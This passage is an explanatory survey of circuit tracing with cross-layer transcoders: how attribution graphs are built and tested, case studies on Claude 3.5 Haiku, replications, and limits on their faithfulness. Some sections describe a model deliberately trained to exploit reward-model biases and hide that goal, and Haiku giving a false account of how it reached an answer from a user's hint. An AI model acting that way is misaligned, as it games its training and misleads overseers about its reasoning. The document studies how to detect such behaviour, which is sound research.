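Here xₖ is the residual stream at layer k, aₖ lists the latents' values there, and ŷ_L is the prediction of the real MLP output y_L. Each pair of layers has its own decoder matrix D. Training minimises

loss = Σ ‖y_L − ŷ_L‖² + λ × Σ tanh(c × sᵢ × aᵢ)

The first sum runs over layers and the second over all latents. The constant c is a setting, and sᵢ is the combined length of all the decoder vectors of latent i. Tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. It is already 0.995 at an input of 3, so strengthening a clearly active latent barely increases the penalty. The penalty is therefore close to a count of the active latents, and it shrinks large values much less than an L1 penalty does.

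Training a CLT takes a lot of compute because of its extra decoders. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 5 million latents for Google's Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. They trained CLTs with up to 10 million latents for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

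### Replacing the model's MLPs

A trained CLT can be used to build a *replacement model*, which runs on the CLT's latents instead of MLP neurons. The CLT's predictions replace every MLP output, while attention works as usual. Ameisen and colleagues tested the largest CLT for the 18-layer model on text where the original model had predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement model's top prediction matched the original's 50% of the time. That is a high rate given that every MLP was replaced at once, but errors in early layers feed into later ones, so the replacement model is a poor stand-in for the original on any particular prompt.

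For this reason, they build a *local replacement model* for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record the CLT's error at each layer and token, and add these errors back as constants, which appear in the graph as error nodes. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token takes from each earlier one, and the normalisation denominators, the numbers by which a transformer divides its vectors before each step to control their size.

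The local replacement model then has exactly the same activations and output as the original model on that prompt. This match is guaranteed by construction, so it is not evidence that the two models would respond the same way to a change.

### Why the influences add up

In the original model, a change in one latent passes through MLP neurons, can alter attention patterns, and changes the normalisation. The CLT bypasses the neurons, and freezing the attention patterns and normalisation removes the other two effects. Only addition and multiplication by fixed matrices remain between one latent and the next, so the source latent's direct contribution to the target is linear. If the source latent's value doubles, that contribution doubles too.

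An edge of the attribution graph is one such contribution. For a source latent s and a target latent t,

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

w(s→t) = Σ (d_s,L)ᵀ J_L e_t

The sum runs over the layers L that the source s writes to before the target t reads. The vector d_s,L is what s writes at layer L per unit of its value, and e_t is the encoder direction of t. The matrix J_L adds up every route from the source's token to the target's token, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The target's score, before JumpReLU applies its threshold, is exactly the sum of its incoming edges.

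The graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the errors and the most likely output tokens. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the CLT does not explain what produced the errors.

### A small graph in numbers

Suppose a model has to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". A latent for Texas is active at the "Dallas" token with a value of 2. It writes (0.6, 0.2) at one layer and (0.2, 0.4) at the next, per unit of its value, which add up to (0.8, 0.6). A later attention head gives the "Dallas" token a weight of 0.5 and copies the vector to the final token as (0.4, 0.3). A latent that promotes the word "Austin" reads there with the encoder direction (1, 2). The connection has a weight of 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1, so the edge is 2 × 1 = 2. (The normalisation would multiply this by another constant, here taken as 1.)

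The rest of this invented graph works in the same way:

| Target | Incoming edges | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | "Dallas" token 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Say a capital | "capital" token 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Football | "Dallas" token 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Say Austin | Texas 2.0; say a capital 1.2; error node 0.6; football −0.2 | 3.6 |
| Output "Austin" | say Austin 1.8; Texas 0.6 | 2.4 |

If every latent has a threshold of 0.5, all of them pass, and each latent's value equals its total. The Texas latent affects the output both directly and through the "say Austin" latent.

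To measure a node's importance, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the edges and turn each target's incoming edges into shares that sum to 1. The inputs to "say Austin" have shares of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and the inputs to the output have shares of 0.75 and 0.25. A path's strength is the product of its shares, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. For Texas, this is 0.25 + 0.50 × 0.75 = 0.625. If S is the matrix of all the shares, a single calculation gives the influence of every node on every other:

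S + S² + S³ + … = (I − S)⁻¹ − I

In the example, the influences on the output are 0.75 for "say Austin", 0.66 for the "Dallas" token, 0.625 for Texas, 0.225 each for "say a capital" and the "capital" token, 0.11 for the error node and 0.04 for football.

### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The pruning algorithm ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for about 80% of the total influence. It then scores each remaining edge by multiplying its share by the influence of its target, and keeps the highest-scoring edges until they account for about 98% of the total score. Ameisen and colleagues chose both thresholds by hand. In the invented graph, the 80% rule would leave only "Dallas", Texas and "say Austin", while a 99% rule would remove only football. Real graphs have far more nodes with very little influence.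 Pruning typically keeps about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges, and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%.

A pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes, so researchers group latents with similar roles into supernodes. In one example, the 18-layer model has to complete "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three latents fire on "Digital", each in different contexts or with different capitalisation. Ameisen and colleagues treat them as one unit because all three promote the same later latents and, for this prompt, all that matters is that the word starts with D.

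The researchers group latents by hand because none of the automatic methods they tried was good enough. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to reduce this work. Experienced researchers can often spot the main mechanism in a graph within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one or two hours, not counting follow-up tests.

### Testing a graph on the original model

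A graph describes the local replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers change a group of latents, insert the resulting change into the original model's MLP outputs, and see whether later latents and the output respond as the graph implies.

In the invented graph, setting Texas to zero should reduce "say Austin" from 3.6 to 1.6 and the output's score from 2.4 to 0.8. Reversing its sign, from 2 to −2, should switch off "say Austin" and lower the score to −0.6. "Say a capital" should not change in either case. Researchers often need the stronger intervention because setting latents to zero may not change a real model's answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the latents capture only part of each mechanism.

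A CLT latent writes to many layers, so adding its direction at each one during the run could count the same effect twice. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by calculating the altered MLP outputs in advance for a range of layers, holding them fixed, and letting the model run freely after those layers. The direct effect on the next latent is then almost certain to match the graph, because the test uses the same fixed weights. The informative results are the effects further along, especially on the model's output.

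### Two steps from Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with the 30-million-latent CLT. They chose their examples from the cases where it worked, about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They labelled and grouped the latents before measuring the effects of any intervention, which makes it harder to adjust the interpretation to fit the results.

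Haiku correctly completes the prompt about Dallas with "Austin". It could have memorised the answer from similar sentences or first inferred that the state is Texas. In the graph, latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas, which combined with latents for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut as well as the two-step route.

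Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents but had little effect on those for saying a capital, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing the latents for saying a capital made Haiku give an answer that was not a capital. In the most convincing test, Lindsey and colleagues swapped Texas for California. They found the California latents by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they suppressed the Texas latents and activated the California latents in the original prompt, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Swaps also worked with places that are not US states, but some needed stronger interventions.

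### A rhyme chosen before the line

Haiku writes one token at a time, but it can represent possible rhymes for a line before it starts writing that line. Lindsey and colleagues gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it replied with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break between the two.

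Suppressing the "rabbit" latents made the model write a different line that led naturally to "habit". The planned word also affected the words before it. In the graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" latents promoted latents for making comparisons. The researchers could change the ending by steering the model away from "rabbit" and "habit" and towards an unrelated word, "green", but only if they did so at the line break. When they injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, the new line ended with the injected word 70% of the time.

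Researchers found latents for a planned word in about half the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) may have had no latent for the planned word.

### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Given "36+59=", Haiku follows two routes at the same time. One estimates the sum (something near 36 plus something near 60 is about 92), and the other works out its last digit (6 plus 9 ends in 5). Together they give 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it got its answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but they found no sign of this method in the graph.

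Some of the latents work like entries in an addition table, firing only when, for example, one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Ameisen and colleagues explain that a model needs a step like this because a latent cannot detect a sum in a single step without also responding to wrong pairs. A latent's score is the sum of a part that depends on the first number and a part that depends on the second. Suppose a latent fires when its score is above zero, and that it fires for every pair that adds to 5. Its scores for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 are then positive. Those two scores have the same total as its scores for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the latent must also fire for at least one of these wrong pairs.

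Suppressing the latents for the 6 changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9, but left the estimate of the answer's size mostly intact. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should give 92, but Haiku answered 91. Researchers can interfere with one of the two routes and largely spare the other, but the description of the routes is not precise enough to predict every digit.

The latent for 6 plus 9 is also active in text without sums. In a list of academic references, it fired where Haiku had to give the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. Replacing this latent with the one for 9 plus 9 changed the predicted year to 1998.

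### Known and unknown names

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, it responded that it could not find a record of such a person. When they asked about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball". The latents for being unable to answer seem to be active by default in any conversation with a user, and latents for familiar people and known answers switch them off. The researchers had expected instead to find something that detects when the model lacks an answer.

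Activating the "known answer" latents in the Batkin prompt made Haiku name an apparently random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing them in the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words that suggest uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical". However, activating the latents for unknown names did not make Haiku refuse to answer about Jordan, so the circuit is only part of the explanation.

The circuit also suggests how one kind of false answer can arise. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Some "known answer" latents were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, and they inhibited the latents for being unable to answer. Suppressing the "known answer" latents strongly enough made the model decline to answer.

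### Working backwards from a hint

Many models write out their reasoning before giving an answer, and developers can read it to check for problems. This check fails if the answer doesn't come from the written reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues compared a problem that Haiku can solve, the square root of 0.64, with one that it cannot solve unaided, the cosine of 23,423. In the second problem, Haiku had to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user said they had worked out the product by hand and got 4.

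Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8 (it is about 0.755), as though it had calculated the value. The graph showed the 4 from the user's hint combining with the 5 to produce 4/5 = 0.8. Suppressing the latents for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the hint, the written reasoning consistently reached the new answer. In the square-root problem, by contrast, Haiku reached the right answer whatever the hint said.

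This case is more relevant than the others to a certificate against deception, because it shows a model giving a false account of where its answer came from. But the researchers had a clear idea of what they would find before they looked, and their graph does not explain why the model used the hint.

### A model with a hidden goal

In the last case, Sam Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues deliberately gave a different model a hidden goal. Developers often use a reward model, a second network that scores a model's responses during training. The researchers trained their model on fictional documents describing biases in such reward models, then rewarded it for exploiting some of them, such as higher scores for recipes that include chocolate. The model also began to exploit biases that were described in the documents but that it had never been rewarded for exploiting, such as supposedly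 higher scores for poems that end with an extra verse about the poem itself. Training also penalised the model for mentioning the biases, so it did not disclose them when asked.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a CLT on this model, using ordinary text and the fictional documents but no conversations. One latent fired almost only on text about the biases. When they formatted 100 short questions and statements as conversations with an assistant, the latent was active in all 100. Without that format, it was active in only one, a request for a poem. The model seemed to have connected the biases with its role as an assistant, so that they were active whatever the subject.

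Suppressing this latent and related ones cut the chance of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. In an answer about law schools, suppression cut the share of sampled endings that told the user to call the emergency services after witnessing a crime from 42% to 6%, and the share that encouraged voting from 56% to 0%. The model had also learned a direct tendency to suggest chocolate in any recipe, which contributed more to the answer than the latents for the biases did. Suppressing those latents still changed its suggested soup ingredient from chocolate to vegetables.

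The "Add chocolate" result is a small example of what Lewis Smith warned about, because part of the behaviour did not depend on any representation of the goal behind it. The other two results are more encouraging because they show that a hidden goal can have a recognisable latent with a measurable effect on what the model writes, even though the model would not disclose the goal.

### What was new

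Researchers had traced detailed circuits before, but mostly in small models doing narrow tasks. Much of the evidence about planning in larger models came from probes that predicted a model's later output from its current activations. This evidence is weak because, as Hanna and Ameisen (2026) explain in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, a probe could predict the future output of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though such a model does not need to plan. For planning, they require a representation that causes both the later word and a context in which that word makes sense. The "rabbit" experiments tested for both effects.

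The work on Haiku gave causal accounts of several steps in a commercial model's computation, including steps that did not appear in the text. In one case, the model was given a pregnant patient's symptoms and suggested asking about visual disturbances. Latents for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although nobody had mentioned it. Suppressing them made the model suggest asking about loss of appetite instead, which fitted another diagnosis the graph had shown as a weaker candidate.

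Some mechanisms also worked across prompts. Haiku can give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the latents for opposites with latents for synonyms taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the right language each time. These tests are far from covering every input, but they show that a circuit can apply to more than one prompt.

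### Open tools and replications

Outside researchers could not repeat the experiments on Haiku because its weights are private. On 29 May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a free library for making attribution graphs of open-weight models. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the library, which can also change latents and measure the effect. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' latents, lets users generate graphs on demand (Lin, *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, 2025). The *circuit-tracer* page on PyPI, the Python package index, lists transcoders for models of up to 27 billion parameters, though only some are cross-layer.

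Other groups have extended the method. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides a library for training CLTs, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adapts attribution graphs to models that take images as well as text. Neuronpedia (2026) has added graphs that trace attention, which the original method leaves frozen.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested the method on a task that other researchers had already partly explained. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small has to continue with a number above 11. Earlier work had found neurons that promote later years and suppress earlier ones, depending on the starting year. Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 latents and found several that fire just before the larger numbers in a sequence, including one that also responded to a date in Roman numerals.

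The results only partly matched the earlier account. The most influential latent promoted high numbers whatever the starting year, so it could promote 62 even when the starting year was 90. Goodfire suggests that this may be because it measured the effect of each latent in isolation. Goodfire had also selected the latents using only the 1711 prompt. One of them affected the output only when the starting year was between 6 and 14, so other latents may have the same effect for other years.

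Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Ameisen works at Anthropic and led the original work, so this is not a fully independent replication. In the simplest task, a model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", which is correct only if a word like "accountant" comes next. The 14-billion-parameter model usually succeeded, while the smallest always chose "a". Latents for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article. Switching them off made "an" less likely, and multiplying their activations by five where a model had failed made it much more likely.

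The results for rhyming were weaker. At the end of a couplet's first line, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the latents for one rhyme and injected those for another. The larger models then used the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, so the latents affected the ending. But the words leading up to it were no better suited to the new rhyme than the original words were. The models mostly seemed to write the line first and deal with the rhyme near the end. In a few couplets, the largest model prepared for a short phrase such as "in the night", but Hanna and Ameisen found no strong evidence that it planned whole lines as Haiku had done with "rabbit".

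## How far an attribution graph matches the model, and for which inputs

Interventions on Haiku confirmed many of the steps inferred from its attribution graphs. But a certificate requires every relevant step to be correct on every prompt, including the steps nobody tested.

A graph can match a model's output, the effects of changing something inside the model, or the steps that produce the output. Matching the output is easiest, and the local replacement model does it automatically because error nodes fill in whatever the transcoder misses. Matching the steps is much harder to establish. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares the problem to sorting algorithms, two of which can return the same list while moving the items in different orders. Two sorting programs that also had to agree after every move would probably be the same program. Olah adds that transcoders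 have less freedom than sorting algorithms because they have to predict the model's real activations at every layer.

### Anthropic's own measurements

Ameisen and colleagues measured 50% agreement between their replacement model and the original on moderately hard prompts, but easier prompts give much higher figures. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model agreed with the original on 98.7% of narrow task prompts. Agreement depends so much on the prompts that neither number is a general measure of quality.

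The share of influence that comes from error nodes is more informative. All the influence in a graph starts either at a token of the prompt or at an error node, and Ameisen and colleagues call the tokens' share the replacement score. The invented graph for Dallas and Austin has a score of 0.89, because its error node supplies 11% of the influence on the output. For a real prompt that the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", a graph made with the largest CLT scored 0.61. The other 39% of the influence came from parts of the computation that nobody can read. (This is one example graph, not an average.)

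The completeness score, a more lenient measure, is the share of each node's immediate input that comes from readable nodes, with more weight on influential nodes. It was 0.80 for the same graph. The two scores differ because errors compound along a path. If a fifth of every node's input comes from errors, about 60% (0.8^2.3) is left after 2.3 steps, the average path length in another of the CLT graphs. Per-layer transcoders had nearly the same completeness, 0.78, but their paths averaged 3.7 steps, which would leave about 40%, close to their actual replacement score of 0.37. Much of the CLT's advantage therefore seems to come from its shorter paths, which are an improvement only if the model's own paths are that short.

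Error nodes can also hide the whole mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku, in scrambled spelling and capitals, for password-stealing software, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal latents. They were not surprised, since the prompt was unlike typical text and the CLT probably predicts such activations badly. But a certificate has to cover prompts like this, because people write them on purpose to get around a model's safeguards.

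To test whether graphs predict interventions, Ameisen and colleagues switched off, one at a time, every latent in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the change in later latents. The rank correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72. That is high enough for a graph to be a good guide to which experiments are worth running, but the correlation compares only the sizes of the effects, not their direction.

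The researchers also perturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way and compared the results. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the differences compounded over further layers. The predicted effect sizes became badly wrong, and the errors were worse with larger dictionaries, even though these reconstruct activations better. The case studies look more successful partly because their tests were easier. The researchers usually changed whole groups of latents, checked whether the effects went in the expected direction, and picked the range of layers where the effect was largest.

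Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from that quarter, which they acknowledge makes the sample biased. Even in those cases, the mechanisms they describe are a small fraction of what the model was doing. The cases do prove that particular mechanisms exist, which is how Lindsey and colleagues present them. They also write that finding no problem in a model with their methods would support only a "very modest update" in a safety case, because the methods might easily have missed one.

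A graph with accurate connections can still mislead if its labels are wrong. While studying addition, Ameisen and colleagues thought a latent represented any sum ending in 5, when it actually represented "6 plus 9". They caught the mistake because they could run the model on every pair of numbers below 100. Refusals have no comparable list of inputs to test, and their graphs may contain dozens of slightly different latents, so similar mistakes would be much harder to notice.

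### Right outputs from the wrong steps

Olah's toy model is a network that returns the absolute value of each number in its input. It uses two neurons per number, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and a transcoder trained on random sparse inputs learns the same solution. Olah then made one input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra latent that fires on this input and writes out the whole answer, a mechanism the network doesn't have. The transcoder memorised the input because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active latent than for three.

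The difference appears as soon as the input changes. Suppose the memorised latent equals ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), writes that value to all three outputs, and is the only latent active near (1, 1, 1). At (1, 1, 1), the transcoder's output matches the network's. If x₁ falls to 0.9, the network returns (0.9, 1, 1), but the transcoder returns (0.9, 0.9, 0.9).

A layer's Jacobian is the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Olah added a penalty for differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the network's, and the memorised latent disappeared. He calls the work very preliminary. He also doubts that a transcoder should match a real model's Jacobian exactly, because superposition spreads each feature over neurons that also do other things.

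*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) made this comparison on real models. In Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between a transcoder's Jacobian and that of the MLP it imitates was about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. Nearly all of the similarity came from latents that copy a single neuron. The other latents together reached about 0.05, and retraining the transcoder from another random seed changed most of them.

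This result is awkward for transcoders, because researchers adopted them in the belief that neurons were too polysemantic to use. In the same study, keeping only the most active neurons and training a small correction gave predictions closer to the original model's than transcoders did. (Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons clearly worse, but they did not use such a correction.) The low similarity does not prove that the other latents are meaningless. Some of them detect specific two-word phrases that no single neuron detects. Superposition would also lower the similarity even for a good transcoder, and the test covers only very small changes. But it is hard to treat a graph as the model's own wiring when most of the latents in the dictionary have so little in common with what the MLP does locally.

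### Why a cross-layer transcoder skips steps

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tests CLTs on a circuit that the researchers built by hand. Four inputs are each 1 or −1, and the network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

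f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and the same goes for c and d with g and h. The second layer has one neuron, which is 1 only if both pairs differ:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers perfectly but never activated a latent at the second layer. Eight latents at the first layer acted as a lookup table. Four of them each activated for one of the input combinations whose answer is true, and wrote the final answer directly. Per-layer transcoders kept the computation in two steps.

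On the input a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, d = −1, the network's e and g are both 1, so i is 1. If a researcher deletes e between the two layers, the sum falls to 1 and i becomes 0. In the CLT, e has no influence on i, so a graph based on the CLT predicts that i will stay at 1. The CLT matches the network's output on every possible input, but it gets this intervention wrong because its intermediate steps differ from the network's.

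This happens because the sparsity penalty on a latent depends on the combined length of its decoder vectors. A latent that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of √4 = 2, whereas four separate latents would have a total of 4. The tanh in the penalty adds to the shortcut's advantage, because a latent that is already clearly active can write to further layers with almost no increase in the penalty, while activating another latent at a later layer adds nearly a full unit. Training therefore favours early latents that write out later results, whether or not the model computes those results early.

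A lookup table grows quickly with the number of inputs. With 20 pairs of inputs instead of two, the real circuit would need 41 neurons, but the table would need 2²⁰, or about a million, latents for the true cases alone. The penalty counts only the latents active on each input, so a large dictionary can hold many entries, but the dictionary would eventually run out of latents or training examples. The researchers accept that shortcuts like this may not be feasible for more complex computations.

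Their evidence from real language models is suggestive. In GPT-2 small, their CLT often had more than three times as many active latents at the first layer as at later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers at every layer. In graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the CLT's contributions to the top output came from the first two layers, while those of the per-layer transcoders came about equally from all layers.

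The two kinds of transcoder can also lead to different explanations of the same behaviour. Gemma 2 2B can recite the MIT software licence, including the word "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". In the per-layer graph, latents for lists of present-tense verbs help produce "sell", and suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling". These latents also fired on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls. The researchers found no counterpart in the CLT, and its graph looked like pure memorisation.

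Nobody knows the true circuit in this case, so the CLT could be right and the intermediate step could be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders. The steering result makes this less likely. But the two sets of transcoders came from different developers, so differences in training may explain some of the disagreement. Ameisen and colleagues had themselves described a similar case. With per-layer transcoders, latents for Copenhagen activated one for Denmark, and the Copenhagen and Denmark latents then reinforced each other over several layers. The CLT graph does not show this interaction, so if the model works that way, the CLT is unfaithful.

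Some readers of the toy-model result questioned how much it mattered. One argued that a single layer could compute the same function, so the missing step might be unimportant. Another cared about unfaithful circuits only if they led to wrong predictions on new inputs, and asked for an input on which the CLT and the network disagree. The researchers replied that a CLT is supposed to show how the model solved the task, and that two different methods can give the same outputs even on new inputs.

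A simple lookup table illustrates both points. One latent is ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), and three more are made by swapping a with b, c with d, or both. The sum of the four equals i on all 16 inputs and for all values between −1 and 1. But at a = 1.5, b = −1.5, c = 0.25 and d = −0.25, the network gives 1 and the table gives 0.5. Tests only within the usual range would not reveal this error.

One possible fix is to penalise each layer's decoder vector separately, so that one latent writing to four layers incurs the same penalty as four latents. The researchers had not tested this, and a reader who had tried it on Qwen 3 models saw little difference in how active latents were distributed across layers. Another possible fix is to let each latent write only to the next few layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski found some preliminary support for the concern behind these fixes in two open CLTs, where the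 latents that relied most on writing to later layers tended to be the least similar to any neuron.

*weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reports evidence of the same problem outside transcoders, in models trained to have very few connections, where researchers prune away everything a task does not need. According to the post, looking for the smallest circuit that still performs well can produce misleading explanations.

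### Why the model looked there

An attention head gives each earlier token a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and copies information from the tokens in proportion to those weights. Attribution graphs include the copying but treat the weights as fixed, so they leave out how the head computed the weights, even when that is the important step.

For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the later one, but not why the model attended to that word. Researchers had already explained this behaviour in much smaller models, so Ameisen and colleagues describe the result as a kind of regression. The graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War has the same problem. It traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the question, but doesn't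 show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, partly filled this gap in July 2025. A head's score for a pair of tokens is qᵀWk, where q is the residual stream at the token that is looking, k is the residual stream at the token it might look at, and W is a fixed matrix. If SAEs describe q and k as sums of latent directions, the score becomes a sum over pairs of latents:

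score = Σ fᵢ gⱼ (dᵢᵀ W dⱼ) + terms for biases and reconstruction errors

Here fᵢ and gⱼ are the values of latents at the two tokens, and dᵢ and dⱼ are their directions. With 200 active latents at each token, a single score has 40,000 such terms, so researchers look at the largest ones.

Kamath and colleagues also calculated how much each head contributed to each connection in a graph. This is impractical with transcoders that are many layers apart, because the number of routes through the heads grows exponentially with the distance. They used SAEs at every layer instead, so that each connection crosses only one layer. However, this makes connections through the MLPs nonlinear, so those connections may depend more on the particular prompt.

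In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, some heads first mark "Sally" as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to aunts' and uncles' names in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" latents from the scores of the relevant heads, Haiku suggested generic aunt names instead of Sally. In the multiple-choice question, the heads respond to latents that mark a correct answer. Moving those latents to another option changed Haiku's choice.

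The method also found that, when Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads respond if a colour and an object match, and others if they clash. The researchers had expected that Haiku might first recall the colour and then compare. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the inputs to the matching and clashing heads changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads seemed to help Haiku check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

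However, explaining a token's score does not fully explain the attention it gets, which also depends on the other tokens' scores. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, the first gets 88% of the attention. If a third token with a score of 3 is added, the first token's share falls to 26%, although its score has not changed. Kamath and colleagues could inspect the other tokens' scores but had no automatic way to find the important tokens. Their account of "Aunt Sally" also left out the effects of word order. They could not fully explain how Haiku identified the correct multiple-choice answer, because error nodes still hid part of the mechanism.

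### From one prompt to every prompt

Even a perfectly faithful graph describes only one prompt because, as Hanna and Ameisen note, its error terms are specific to that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues write that the field's ultimate goal is a circuit whose units and connections are valid everywhere, and that their own graphs fall short of this goal.

Graphs from different prompts are hard to compare because two graphs can share a mechanism without sharing any latents. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. The latents also became more specific as the dictionary grew.

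Graphs also leave out inactive latents, which can matter as much as active ones. Haiku names Michael Jordan's sport partly because its latents for being unable to answer are suppressed. The researchers found those latents by comparing Jordan with an unknown name. A certificate would have to cover every latent, out of tens of millions, that might be active on some other prompt.

The CLT's weights are the same for every prompt, so they offer a more general approach. The fixed part of the connection from a latent s to a later latent t is

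V(s→t) = (sum of the vectors that s writes before t's layer) · eₜ

where eₜ is the encoder direction of t. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest of these weights for a latent that promotes the names of games, many of the connected latents had no clear relation to games. They attribute this to interference. With millions of latents writing to the same residual stream, many directions overlap by accident. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in size, but the largest of ten million such accidents would be about 0.08. Accidental connections can therefore dominate a list of the strongest ones.

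Most of these connections seem to do nothing on ordinary text. For a sample of 1,000 latents in the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues checked which connected pairs were ever active together in about 150 million tokens. Even among the strongest positive weights, beyond the top one in a million, a significant proportion of the pairs never were. They can filter out such connections by multiplying each weight by a measure of how often the two latents are active together:

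adjusted weight = V(s→t) × E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ]

Here aₛ and aₜ are the latents' values, and E is the average over a large sample of text. With this adjustment, many more of the game latent's strongest connections made sense.

The adjustment is useful for exploring a model, but a certificate needs weights that apply to all inputs, and the adjustment makes them depend on averages over a sample. Two latents that are never active together in 150 million tokens might be active together on an unusual prompt, and the connection between them would then have an effect. The adjustment also hides inhibition. If one latent always switches another off, the two are never active together, so the adjusted weight is zero however strong the connection is.

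Restricting the inputs works better. Ameisen and colleagues studied all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99, and kept only latents active on at least ten of them. Most of the connections between these latents were easy to interpret. For example, latents for "6 plus 9" and "7 plus 8" both feed into latents for numbers ending in 5. But these additions are a small, well-defined set, and there is no similar way to list every conversation in which a model might deceive someone. The fixed weights also leave out connections that pass through attention.

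### Proofs about very small models

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved something about models on all their inputs, for transformers with one layer, one attention head and no MLP. Each model reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and has to give the largest. A computer can try all 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, but understanding the model makes this unnecessary.

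The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next number down and copies whatever it attends to, so the model usually outputs the largest number. Gross and colleagues used the structure of the model to reduce the problem to "pure" sequences, which contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other. If the model is right on all the pure sequences that use numbers from a given input and keep its largest and last numbers, it must also be right on that input. This is roughly because a mixture of distracting numbers cannot be worse than the worst of them alone. Shorter proofs also rely on attention depending almost entirely on the size of the number attended to.

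| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check pure sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use simplified attention | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

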